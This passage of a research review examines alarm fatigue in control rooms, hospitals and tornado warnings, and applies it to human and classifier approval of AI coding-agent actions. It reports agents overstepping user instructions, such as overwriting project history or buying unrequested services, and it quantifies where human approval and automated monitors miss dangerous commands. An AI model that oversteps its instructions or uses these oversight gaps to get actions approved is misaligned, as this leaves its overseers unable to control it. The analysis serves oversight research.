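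The nearest evidence is a 2003 study by Guillaume and colleagues, described by Suied and colleagues, that tested the rules for perceived urgency on synthetic alarms and recordings of alarms from military aircraft. The rules accurately predicted the ratings of the synthetic alarms, but some of the real ones did not fit. Operators had probably learned what those alarms meant and judged their urgency by that meaning instead of the sound. If experience can change how urgent an alarm seems, months of false alarms could make even a fast, high-pitched one seem routine.

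## Do professionals and the public behave as laboratory subjects do?

Field studies of the cry-wolf effect have had mixed results. At five American air traffic centres, controllers responded to true alerts just as reliably where false ones were more common. In a children's hospital, nurses took longer to reach patients whose monitors had sounded many needless alarms. Some studies of tornado warnings found that false alarms had a harmful effect, and others found no effect. The results probably differ partly because some people can see the danger for themselves and others can't. None of these studies randomly assigned people to alarms with different PPVs, so it is hard to be sure.

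### Air traffic controllers

A conflict alert appears on a controller's radar display when two aircraft seem about to come closer than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports. They noted whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, and how long the change took.

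Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Centres with a larger share of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert appeared.

Laboratory results would not have predicted a large effect here, because the average PPV was 0.53 and Getty's participants mostly responded quickly at PPVs of 0.39 and above. The comparison also involved only five centres, which may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in their alerts, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

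The US Federal Aviation Administration had asked for a similar study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, reviewed 607 conflict alerts, some from centres like those above and some from facilities that handle traffic near airports. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts at the centres and 44% at the airport facilities. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, a breach of the separation rules. In 67% of the cases where controllers did respond, they had already acted before the alert.

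Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of the alerts were nuisances, meaning that they were correct by the system's rules but gave the controller no useful information. Of every 100 alerts at the centres between airports, 38 got a response, and in about 13 of these the controller first acted after the alert. They seem to have counted the other 87 as nuisances, which matches the upper estimate. But this method would also count an alert that a controller wrongly ignored as a nuisance. The absence of errors is reassuring, but finding none after at least 267 unanswered alerts is still compatible with a rate of one error per hundred unanswered alerts.

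A system in West Africa had a far lower PPV. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, collected all 315 short-term conflict alerts from one region's upper airspace between January and November 2023. No incident occurred, and three experienced controllers who reviewed the alerts found that 313 were false, a PPV of 0.006. In 229 cases the system had mistaken one aircraft for two because the aircraft's radar position did not match the position it had broadcast.

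Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it. The other seven simply suppressed the alerts because there were so many, although the system averaged only about one a day. Nineteen also reported a heavier workload, and 10 said the false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic.

Many of these false alerts were easy to recognise. An alert caused by two labels for one aircraft at the same position is obviously false, so a controller can dismiss it and still take others seriously. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, every red light looked the same. The controllers' system also had other, more accurate alarms that warned of conflicts earlier. But there were only two true alerts in 11 months, so nobody can tell how the seven controllers who suppressed alerts would have responded to a conflict they had not already seen.

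### Nurses and patient monitors

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 40 patients and their 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Reviewers judged from the recordings that 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on a general ward had warranted treatment or a consultation.

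The researchers timed how long a nurse outside the room took to enter or look in after a potentially critical alarm. They compared these times with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Needless alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Median response (minutes) | Time by which 75% had a response (minutes) | Response time in the statistical model (minutes) |
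|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

Modelled response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward from the lowest group to the highest. The observed times on the ward resemble Getty's laboratory results, in which most responses were either quick or slow. The median time on the ward hardly changed, but a quarter of the responses in the highest group took nearly an hour or more. Those 58 alarms may have come from only a few of the 20 ward patients, though, since some patients had far more alarms than others.

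The delays may have causes other than a loss of trust in the alarms. Bonafide and colleagues studied too few nurses to adjust for workload. A nurse busy with another patient responds late and leaves a loose sensor to keep setting off alarms, so slow responses can cause high alarm counts as well as result from them. The researchers also stopped timing at any visit to the room, even if the nurse had come for another reason.

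The study is also better evidence about the number of alarms than about the PPV. On the ward, 99% of alarms needed no action, so the PPV can have differed by only a few percentage points between the groups, while the number of times the monitor had sounded did differ.

Nurses did respond quickly to some alarms. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes a later study by Bonafide's group, in which nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. The researchers suggested that nurses judge how likely an alarm is to be real. Response times also varied with the number of patients per nurse, how long the nurse had been working, and fatigue.

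Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found a similar difference in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. The researchers estimated that another 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median for the most severe alarms, but about 21 seconds for the others. However, staff confirm an alarm by pressing a button, which they can do without treating the patient. The researchers also could not tell which alarms were false.

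### Do responses recover when alarms become fewer?

If false alarms cause the delays, removing them should make staff respond better. Hospitals have tried this, with mixed results.

In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses in intensive care began using a manual on alarms. False alarms fell by 54%, and the share of alarms with an effective response rose from 39% to 47%. A response counted as effective if the nurse interpreted the alarm and dealt with its cause or told a doctor. The increase in effective responses is modest for such a large fall in false alarms, and some of it may come from the manual's advice on how to respond.

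*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* found that nurses who received the reminder adjusted alarm limits and cancelled unnecessary measurements more often than a control group did. Compared with their own earlier performance, they also had fewer repeated alarms and responded faster, but they might have improved anyway with practice, or because they knew that researchers were watching.

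Average response times rose in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, a before-and-after study in two intensive care units, from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in the children's unit and from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds in the general one. These averages exclude responses that took more than 20 seconds, the kind a cry-wolf effect would be most likely to produce. An intervention that eliminated many very late responses could therefore look like a failure.

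### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. About three quarters of warnings are false by this definition.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties in different parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004. Where the share of warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The result held when they calculated the share over different areas and periods. They also concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false warnings to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to issue fewer false warnings.

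These effects are large, but casualties are indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings. More people may die in one region because they ignore warnings, or because their homes are weaker or harder to leave in time. Researchers had to ask people what they did.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties with a higher share of false warnings. Their estimates imply that each 10-percentage-point increase in that share went with 18% lower odds of taking any action, and 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

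Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found no such effect in online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. Their estimates imply that the odds of taking action were 3% to 6% higher where the share of false warnings was 10 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The share of false warnings varied little across the south-eastern counties, which could have hidden an effect, but the surveys were large enough to make up for this. The average share was nearly 90%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. Judging by the reported significance levels, a 10-point rise in the share probably lowered the odds by no more than 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, well below the 18% that Trainor and colleagues found.

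The two results could both be right if people stop adjusting once nearly all warnings are false, so that a household responds much the same whether nine in ten of its past warnings were false or all of them were. Getty's participants had already slowed down at a PPV of 0.25, and most of the south-eastern counties had a lower PPV than that.

The effect that Trainor and colleagues found may also have a cause other than the share of false warnings. Their 804 households lived in the areas of only 17 events, so that share had at most 17 different values. The analysis did not adjust for the strength of the storm, although the events ranged from false alarms to some very violent tornadoes. Each county's share of false warnings also included the year of the event. A false warning therefore raised the county's share a little, and may also have come with milder weather that gave people less reason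 to shelter.

In both studies, people misjudged how often warnings were false. About 65% of Trainor's respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, although more than half of the warnings in most of their counties had been false. Lim's participants estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false, less than half of the real figure, and their estimates did not correlate with their county's record.

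People's beliefs about false alarms do not consistently predict their behaviour, which is a problem for any simple account of the cry-wolf effect. In Berlin, students' estimates of the PPV predicted their behaviour better than trust did. But the households in Trainor's study responded to their county's false-alarm record apparently without being aware of it, and their own ratings of false alarms did not predict what they did. In Lim's surveys, people were slightly more likely to take action if they thought false alarms were more common, and also if they thought warnings were more accurate. Perhaps those who care most about tornadoes give higher answers to both questions.

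Households also experience warnings differently from forecasters, because even a true warning usually leaves a given home undamaged. Suppose that a tornado damages one in 200 homes in the area of a true warning. If a quarter of warnings are true, a home in the warned area has a 1 in 800 chance of being damaged. If forecasters improved until half of their warnings were true, the chance would be 1 in 400. Either way, almost every warning would pass without harm to the household, so the family would be unlikely to notice the improvement.

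People do not treat every warning that comes to nothing as a mistake. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a justified warning of an event that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. Lim's participants mostly reported relief and gratitude when a warning came to nothing, and 58% agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen to the next one. They were reporting their intentions, however, and 44% also agreed that false alarms made them more critical of future warnings.

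### Why is the record mixed?

The results fit fairly well with how easily each group can check an alarm. Controllers always have the radar picture in front of them. The nurses whom Bonafide and colleagues filmed got a text message with a room number and the word "monitor", so they had to walk to the room to learn more. Among Lim's participants, 55% said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, which can use up much of the warning time. The pattern agrees with the Berlin finding that a quick check removes most of the cry-wolf effect. But controllers, nurses and householders differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

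Controllers often see a conflict coming before the alert sounds, so its past reliability has little chance to influence their response. A controller who has already turned an aircraft is not complying with the alert that follows. Prompt action in such cases shows that controllers are good at their job, but it is little evidence of how much they trust the alerts. To test for a cry-wolf effect, researchers would need to study the conflicts that controllers had not noticed, which are also the ones the alert is meant to catch.

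The seriousness of the danger alone cannot explain why controllers did better, since nurses and people in the path of a tornado also face life-threatening situations. But it helps explain differences within a job. By the cost rule, nurses should respond quickly to an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm even if it is usually false, and they did respond quickly.

Procedures don't explain much either. American controllers must evaluate the reason for every alert without delay, and officials advise most people to shelter as soon as they receive a tornado warning, but many people don't. In Lim's surveys, people who had taken no action were about three times as likely to say they hadn't believed the storm was a threat as to say they had doubted the alert's accuracy. Controllers may follow their rule more often than the figures suggest, because the radar data don't show when a controller evaluates an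 alert and decides that no action is needed.

Without random assignment, field studies can understate or overstate the cry-wolf effect. A busy air traffic centre may have more false alerts but also more experienced controllers, which would hide the effect. A short-staffed ward may have more alarms because nobody has time to fix the sensors, and slower responses because there are too few staff, which would look like a cry-wolf effect.

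Simulations of control rooms could avoid this problem if they varied how often alarms were false. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of 23 received every alarm, while another received only the critical ones. Comparing them can show whether fewer alarms make a crisis easier to manage. But every session contained a real fault, so participants had little opportunity to learn that alarms were usually false.

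A further obstacle is that the cry-wolf effect is hardest to measure when true alarms are rare, which is when it matters most. A researcher needs about 200 true alarms in each group compared to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the response rate from 90% to 80%. If 1% of alarms are true, as on the children's ward, that means 20,000 alarms per group. Bonafide and colleagues recorded about 5,000 in all, and timed responses to potentially critical alarms whether or not they needed action.

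### Which laboratory findings hold in the field?

Professionals clearly respond faster to some alarms than to others, as the experiments with likelihood alarms and urgent signals suggest. The hospital studies cannot separate the effect of likelihood from that of urgency, because an alarm for a lethal rhythm differs from a routine one in its sound, its meaning and its chance of being true. The controllers' results are consistent with the laboratory finding that people cope well with false alarms when they can check them at a glance. There is also moderate evidence that nurses respond more slowly after many needless alarms.

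No study has confirmed that a lower PPV by itself makes people outside the laboratory respond less. The tornado studies come closest to testing this, but their results conflict. Studies also haven't shown that professionals become more responsive again when the PPV rises, because the hospital interventions also changed how nurses handled alarms.

It is unknown whether individual professionals match probabilities or answer nearly all alarms or none, because the field studies report response rates only for whole groups. The West African controllers described two habits, analysing the alerts and suppressing them, which suggests that individuals differ more than that they all respond to a similar share of alerts. But these are self-reports, and nobody observed the controllers at work.

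A hospital installing better alarm filters could test several of these points at once. It could introduce the filters ward by ward in random order and record each nurse's responses throughout. This would let it compare wards with different PPVs, and every ward would still get the filters before long.

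## How do people respond to approval requests from AI agents?

People approve nearly all requests from AI agents, and they are usually right to, because most are harmless. But they also approve most of the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused about one dangerous command in seven overall, and only about one in 20 after answering 50 or more requests.

### Alarm terms for approval requests

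An approval request is a true alarm if the person should stop the action and a false alarm if the action is harmless. A person heeds the request by examining the action before deciding, and discounts it by approving the action without reading it. A cry-wolf effect would therefore appear as people approving a growing share of requests without reading them.

Approval requests are easier to discount than alarms. An operator can ignore an alarm and keep working, but an agent waits for an answer to its request, so the quickest way to continue is to click "approve". An alarm also means that a detector has found signs of danger, whereas a routine request means only that the agent's next action is of a type that needs permission, such as running a command or using the network.

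Figures from OpenAI give a rough idea of the PPV. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 took place inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where the agent can do little damage. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user who approved actions by hand. An automated reviewer examined them instead and refused seven. If it judged them all correctly, the PPV was about 1%, a tenth of the lowest value in the Berlin experiments. However, the reviewer makes mistakes, and the proportions vary with the kind of work.

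### Does a high approval rate mean that people are not reading?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions, and suggested that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this. If 1% of requests are for harmful actions, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, and someone who approves without reading approves 100%. The users refused a larger share of requests than OpenAI's automated reviewer did, perhaps because they turned down some harmless actions they did not want.

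Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan contains far more choices that a user might want to change than a command to list some files does, so people would reject plans more often even if they read both equally carefully.

Standing permissions are better evidence that people find the requests tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node script, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with requests switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let it run every command that began with "python".

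Writing such a rule is much like switching off an alarm. It also makes the approval rate harder to interpret, because people who have switched off their requests no longer count towards it. Those who still answer requests may be more careful than average or work on more sensitive projects.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request gave too little information, as when a user approves a routine-looking setup script without seeing its contents. Some reports involved both problems. The reports cannot show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out the sessions in which it did no harm.

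### A planted dangerous command

To find out whether people examine requests, researchers need some requests whose right answer they already know. In Anthropic's experiment, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request partway through each tester's session. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered.

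The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a program that uses a language model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did equally well in long and short sessions.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
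| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, together they would have caught 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone.

All 910 approvals were known to be mistakes, unlike the approvals in the usage data. But the result doesn't show how many testers read the command. If only one in seven did, nearly all of those who read it recognised the danger, but if half did, only about a quarter of them recognised it.

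### Weak points of the experiment

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful or reassured them that nothing could go wrong. It is also unclear how much they knew about programming. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", while the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) quotes, calls them "paid developers". Someone who cannot read commands would miss a dangerous one even after checking it carefully.

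Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the results cannot show whether a few testers would have caught nearly all such commands or everyone would have caught about one in seven. The refusal rates of 17% and, later, 5% also come from different people, and Anthropic does not say that the position of the dangerous command was random. If fast, careless testers got through more requests before the dangerous command appeared, they would have made up more of the later group, and the refusal rate would have fallen even if nobody's attention had declined.

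Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had a product to support. It also did not report how often the testers refused harmless requests. Their catch rate alone doesn't show how well they could identify dangerous requests, because someone who refused half of all requests at random would catch half of the dangerous ones. If the testers refused 3% of harmless requests, the same share that ordinary users refuse of all requests, their d′ was about 0.8, which would mean they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, but poorly. The classifier's d′ would be about 3.9, assuming the 0.4% false-alarm rate from an earlier test.

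Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded the harm in each one. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This agrees with the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison would be misleading if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

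### Habituation or a learned low PPV?

If the decline over a session was real, it has at least two possible causes. People may have habituated, responding less to requests simply because they kept recurring, or they may have learned that few requests were harmful. Each harmless request would contribute to both effects, so the experiment cannot separate them.

Learning alone could produce a steep decline. A tester who initially considers every PPV equally likely should put the chance that the next request is dangerous at one in seven after five harmless requests, and at one in 52 after 50. Researchers could separate learning from habituation by giving two groups the same number of requests but planting several obvious dangers among the early ones for only one group. Habituation should affect both groups, but only the group without early dangers would learn that requests are almost never dangerous.

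An independent experiment suggests that a higher PPV does not quickly make people stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The table compares three ways of asking for permission. A request counts as true if the action went beyond the task.

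| Who decided | Participants | Requests per person | PPV | True requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 18 | 0.39 | 60% |
| An automated reviewer first, then the participant | 44 | 10 | 0.70 | 54% |
| The participant's own rules first, then the participant | 35 | about 11 | about 0.52 | 33% |

People who got fewer requests, with a larger share of them true, did not refuse more of the true ones. Those who had written their own rules refused the fewest, perhaps because the rules made them feel protected. But they were asked only about the kinds of action they had set to "ask", so their requests were not quite comparable with the others. Nobody answered more than 18 requests, so participants had little time to learn the PPV or to tire. Some true requests were also not dangerous. One was to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants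 in the first group allowed.

### Why did the Berlin students check when the testers did not?

In the second Berlin experiment, students checked most red lights even when nine in ten were false alarms. Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through. The two results measure different things, since a tester who read a command and misjudged it would still have counted as checking in the Berlin experiment. There are also several reasons to expect the testers to check less than the students did.

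Perhaps most importantly, a routine request resembles a green light more than a red one, because it gives no warning and perhaps 99% of the actions behind such requests are harmless. The Berlin students checked almost none of their green lights when 98% were right. On this view, the testers did roughly what the Berlin results would predict.

The testers were also busy with coding, and the Berlin students too ignored most red lights at a PPV of 0.1 when they had an extra task. The students lost points for every wrong decision, but the testers apparently risked nothing by approving. The check in the Berlin study also gave a definite answer, whereas a person who reads a command has to work out what it would do.

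Sometimes the request lacks the information needed to judge it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 proposed actions. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copies raw invoice data into a report and asks to send that. The recipient and file name both look fine. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

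| Information in the request | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Volunteers could recognise two thirds of the forbidden actions only from earlier steps, so those who saw the short description could not have avoided many of their mistakes. The extra information helped, although the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even so, volunteers who saw the short description approved 73% of all actions when half were forbidden, so people may lean towards approval even before they tire.

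Missing information probably doesn't explain Anthropic's result, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous in themselves. The low PPV, the lack of any warning and the pressure of other work are more likely reasons, but no experiment has measured how much each contributes.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

People who do read every request may still overlook the rare dangerous one. In visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport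 screeners also show the effect, and according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it has proved hard to reduce.

Caruso and colleagues attribute this rare-target effect mainly to people wanting more evidence before they report a target. The targets remain as easy to tell apart from other objects. In a leading model, people also give up the search sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the effect mainly to drifting attention. In their experiment, 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

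Feedback seems to strengthen the effect. In several tasks, the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, probably because this taught them how rare the targets were. Users of an agent get similar feedback whenever they approve an action and nothing goes wrong, but they may not discover a mistaken approval until much later, if at all.

The rare-target effect cannot account for most of the testers' misses. At a miss rate of 40%, testers would have refused the planted command 60% of the time if they had all read it. They refused it only 13.6% of the time, so many probably did not read it or did not understand it. But dangerous requests may be rarer than the targets in most laboratory searches, in which case the effect could produce a miss rate above 40%.

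### What developers report about their own habits

Surveys suggest that developers examine some requests much more closely than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed and 21% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time. But 77% took more care over requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. They apparently judge from a request's content how serious or likely the danger is, much as nurses respond faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms.

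In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%). Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. They may not think of a command as something to review, although it can delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code.

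Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. People who use agents more might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

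These are people's own accounts, and experiments suggest that people are poor judges of how well they supervise an agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but when defective code passed its checks, they often missed the defect while feeling highly confident. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

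### Automated review

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second AI system answer most approval requests in place of the user. In the version of Claude Code that Anthropic described in March 2026, reading files and editing the project's own files need no review. Most other actions go to the second system, a classifier that works in two stages, like Cazares's pair of scanners. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines only the actions that the first stage stopped, which reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%.

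As with the scanners, the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The first stage alone missed about 7% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat an instruction to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

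If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, these rates imply about five false blocks for every true one, a PPV of 0.17. But the agent handles most blocks itself. It receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false block usually means only that the agent has to try again. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI's reviewer spares people even more interruptions. It refused seven of the 720 requests. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user had to answer three requests instead of 720. In a separate test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which agents overstepped their instructions.

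Both companies warn that automated review can fail. Anthropic acknowledged in March that automated review might be a step backwards for someone who examines every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The true miss rate may also be higher than 17%, because the 52 test cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that were flagged afterwards, and so included no dangers that went unnoticed. Some dangers do go unnoticed in tests, where 110 of the 1,053 planted commands got past both the tester and the classifier.

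## What share of false requests could an approval system tolerate?

People who cannot check an agent's requests may start approving them without scrutiny once about half are false. People who can check a request in seconds and are not too busy might keep doing so even when nine in ten are false. Both figures are inferred from alarm experiments, because no published study appears to have measured how often people examine agents' requests as the share of false ones varies over a wide range.

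### Why no single figure holds

Under the cost rule, a request to delete a customer database deserves attention at a far lower PPV than a request to rename a file, because a wrongful deletion would do more damage.

People also disagree about which requests are false. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers, each judging the same 125 actions by coding agents. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one 87. If an agent asked for approval of all 125, the PPV would be 0.64 by the cautious reviewer's standard and 0.30 by the pragmatic reviewer's. Turan chose mostly hard cases, so routine commands should cause less disagreement.

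A PPV measured with one agent may not hold for another. *CURA* (2026) tested an alarm that warns when an agent operating a computer is going wrong. At the same threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled when a more advanced model planned the agent's work.

Designers could let users choose their own threshold, but *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that users often cannot identify the best setting, partly because the information they need is hard to collect. For example, a user whose agent has caused no visible harm for a month can't easily tell whether the filter caught harmful actions or there were none to catch.

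### From alarms to requests

The table converts the results from the simulated chemical plant into numbers of false requests. Its last column shows the highest false-alarm rate at which a filter could still reach each PPV, assuming that five actions in 1,000 are harmful and the filter catches 90% of the harmful ones.

| PPV | False requests per 10 true ones | Without a check | With a quick check and moderate workload | Highest false-alarm rate |
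|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | Nearly everyone responds | Most alarms checked | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 10 | People split | Most alarms checked | 0.45% |
| 0.3 | 23 | About 30% answered | Most alarms checked | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 90 | About 16% answered | Most alarms checked | 4.1% |

With a quick check, the filter can therefore make about 20 times as many false alarms as it could if designers wanted nearly everyone to respond without checking. The tolerable false-alarm rate falls as harmful actions become rarer. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, even a PPV of 0.1 would require a false-alarm rate below about 0.08%.

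Some differences between alarms and requests suggest that people will tolerate a smaller share of false requests than the table implies. Unlike an ignored red light, an unanswered request holds up the agent. The students also worked for less than an hour, while a developer may use an agent for months. When the students had an extra task, they ignored most red lights at a PPV of 0.1 but checked most at 0.3, so a busy developer's limit might lie between those values. However, a harmful action can do far more damage than a faulty container, which gives people more reason to check.

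The ranges apply best to requests that a filter has flagged as suspicious, because the red light was also a warning. They don't cover PPVs below 0.1, which are probably common among agents that ask about every action. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands under roughly those conditions.

Current filters vary widely in how close they come to these limits. With the error rates Anthropic reported in March, its classifier would reach a PPV of about 0.5 in this example. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a user should hear about an agent's decision. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrongly flagged between 22% and 88% of the decisions that needed no disclosure, depending on the benchmark and the method. The samples were deliberately hard, so the rates on everyday work should be lower. But a filter that flagged 22% of harmless actions would send about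 219 false requests per 1,000 actions, and its PPV would be below 0.02.

### A thousand actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful. The user matches probabilities, which here means examining a randomly chosen share of requests equal to the PPV. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the user recognises and refuses every harmful action they examine.

If the agent asks about everything, the PPV is 0.005, so the user examines five requests in 1,000 and will almost certainly miss all the harmful ones. A filter that catches 90% of harmful actions and has a false-alarm rate of 1% sends an average of 4.5 true requests and 10 false ones. The user examines 31% of these and stops an average of 1.4 harmful actions. The table also gives results for two better filters. Its last column replaces matching with a curve closer to the Berlin averages, in which people match up to a PPV of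 0.6 and examine 95% of requests when the PPV is higher.

| What the agent asks about | Requests | PPV | Harmful actions stopped, matching | Harmful actions stopped, with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Filter catching 90%, false-alarm rate 1% | 14.5 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Filter catching 90%, false-alarm rate 0.2% | 6.5 | 0.69 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Filter catching 70%, false-alarm rate 0.05% | 4.0 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

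If the agent asked about everything, people would probably stop more dangerous commands than matching predicts. Anthropic's testers still refused about 5% of dangerous commands late in a session, which would be 0.25 of the five here. That is far fewer than people would stop with any of the filters.

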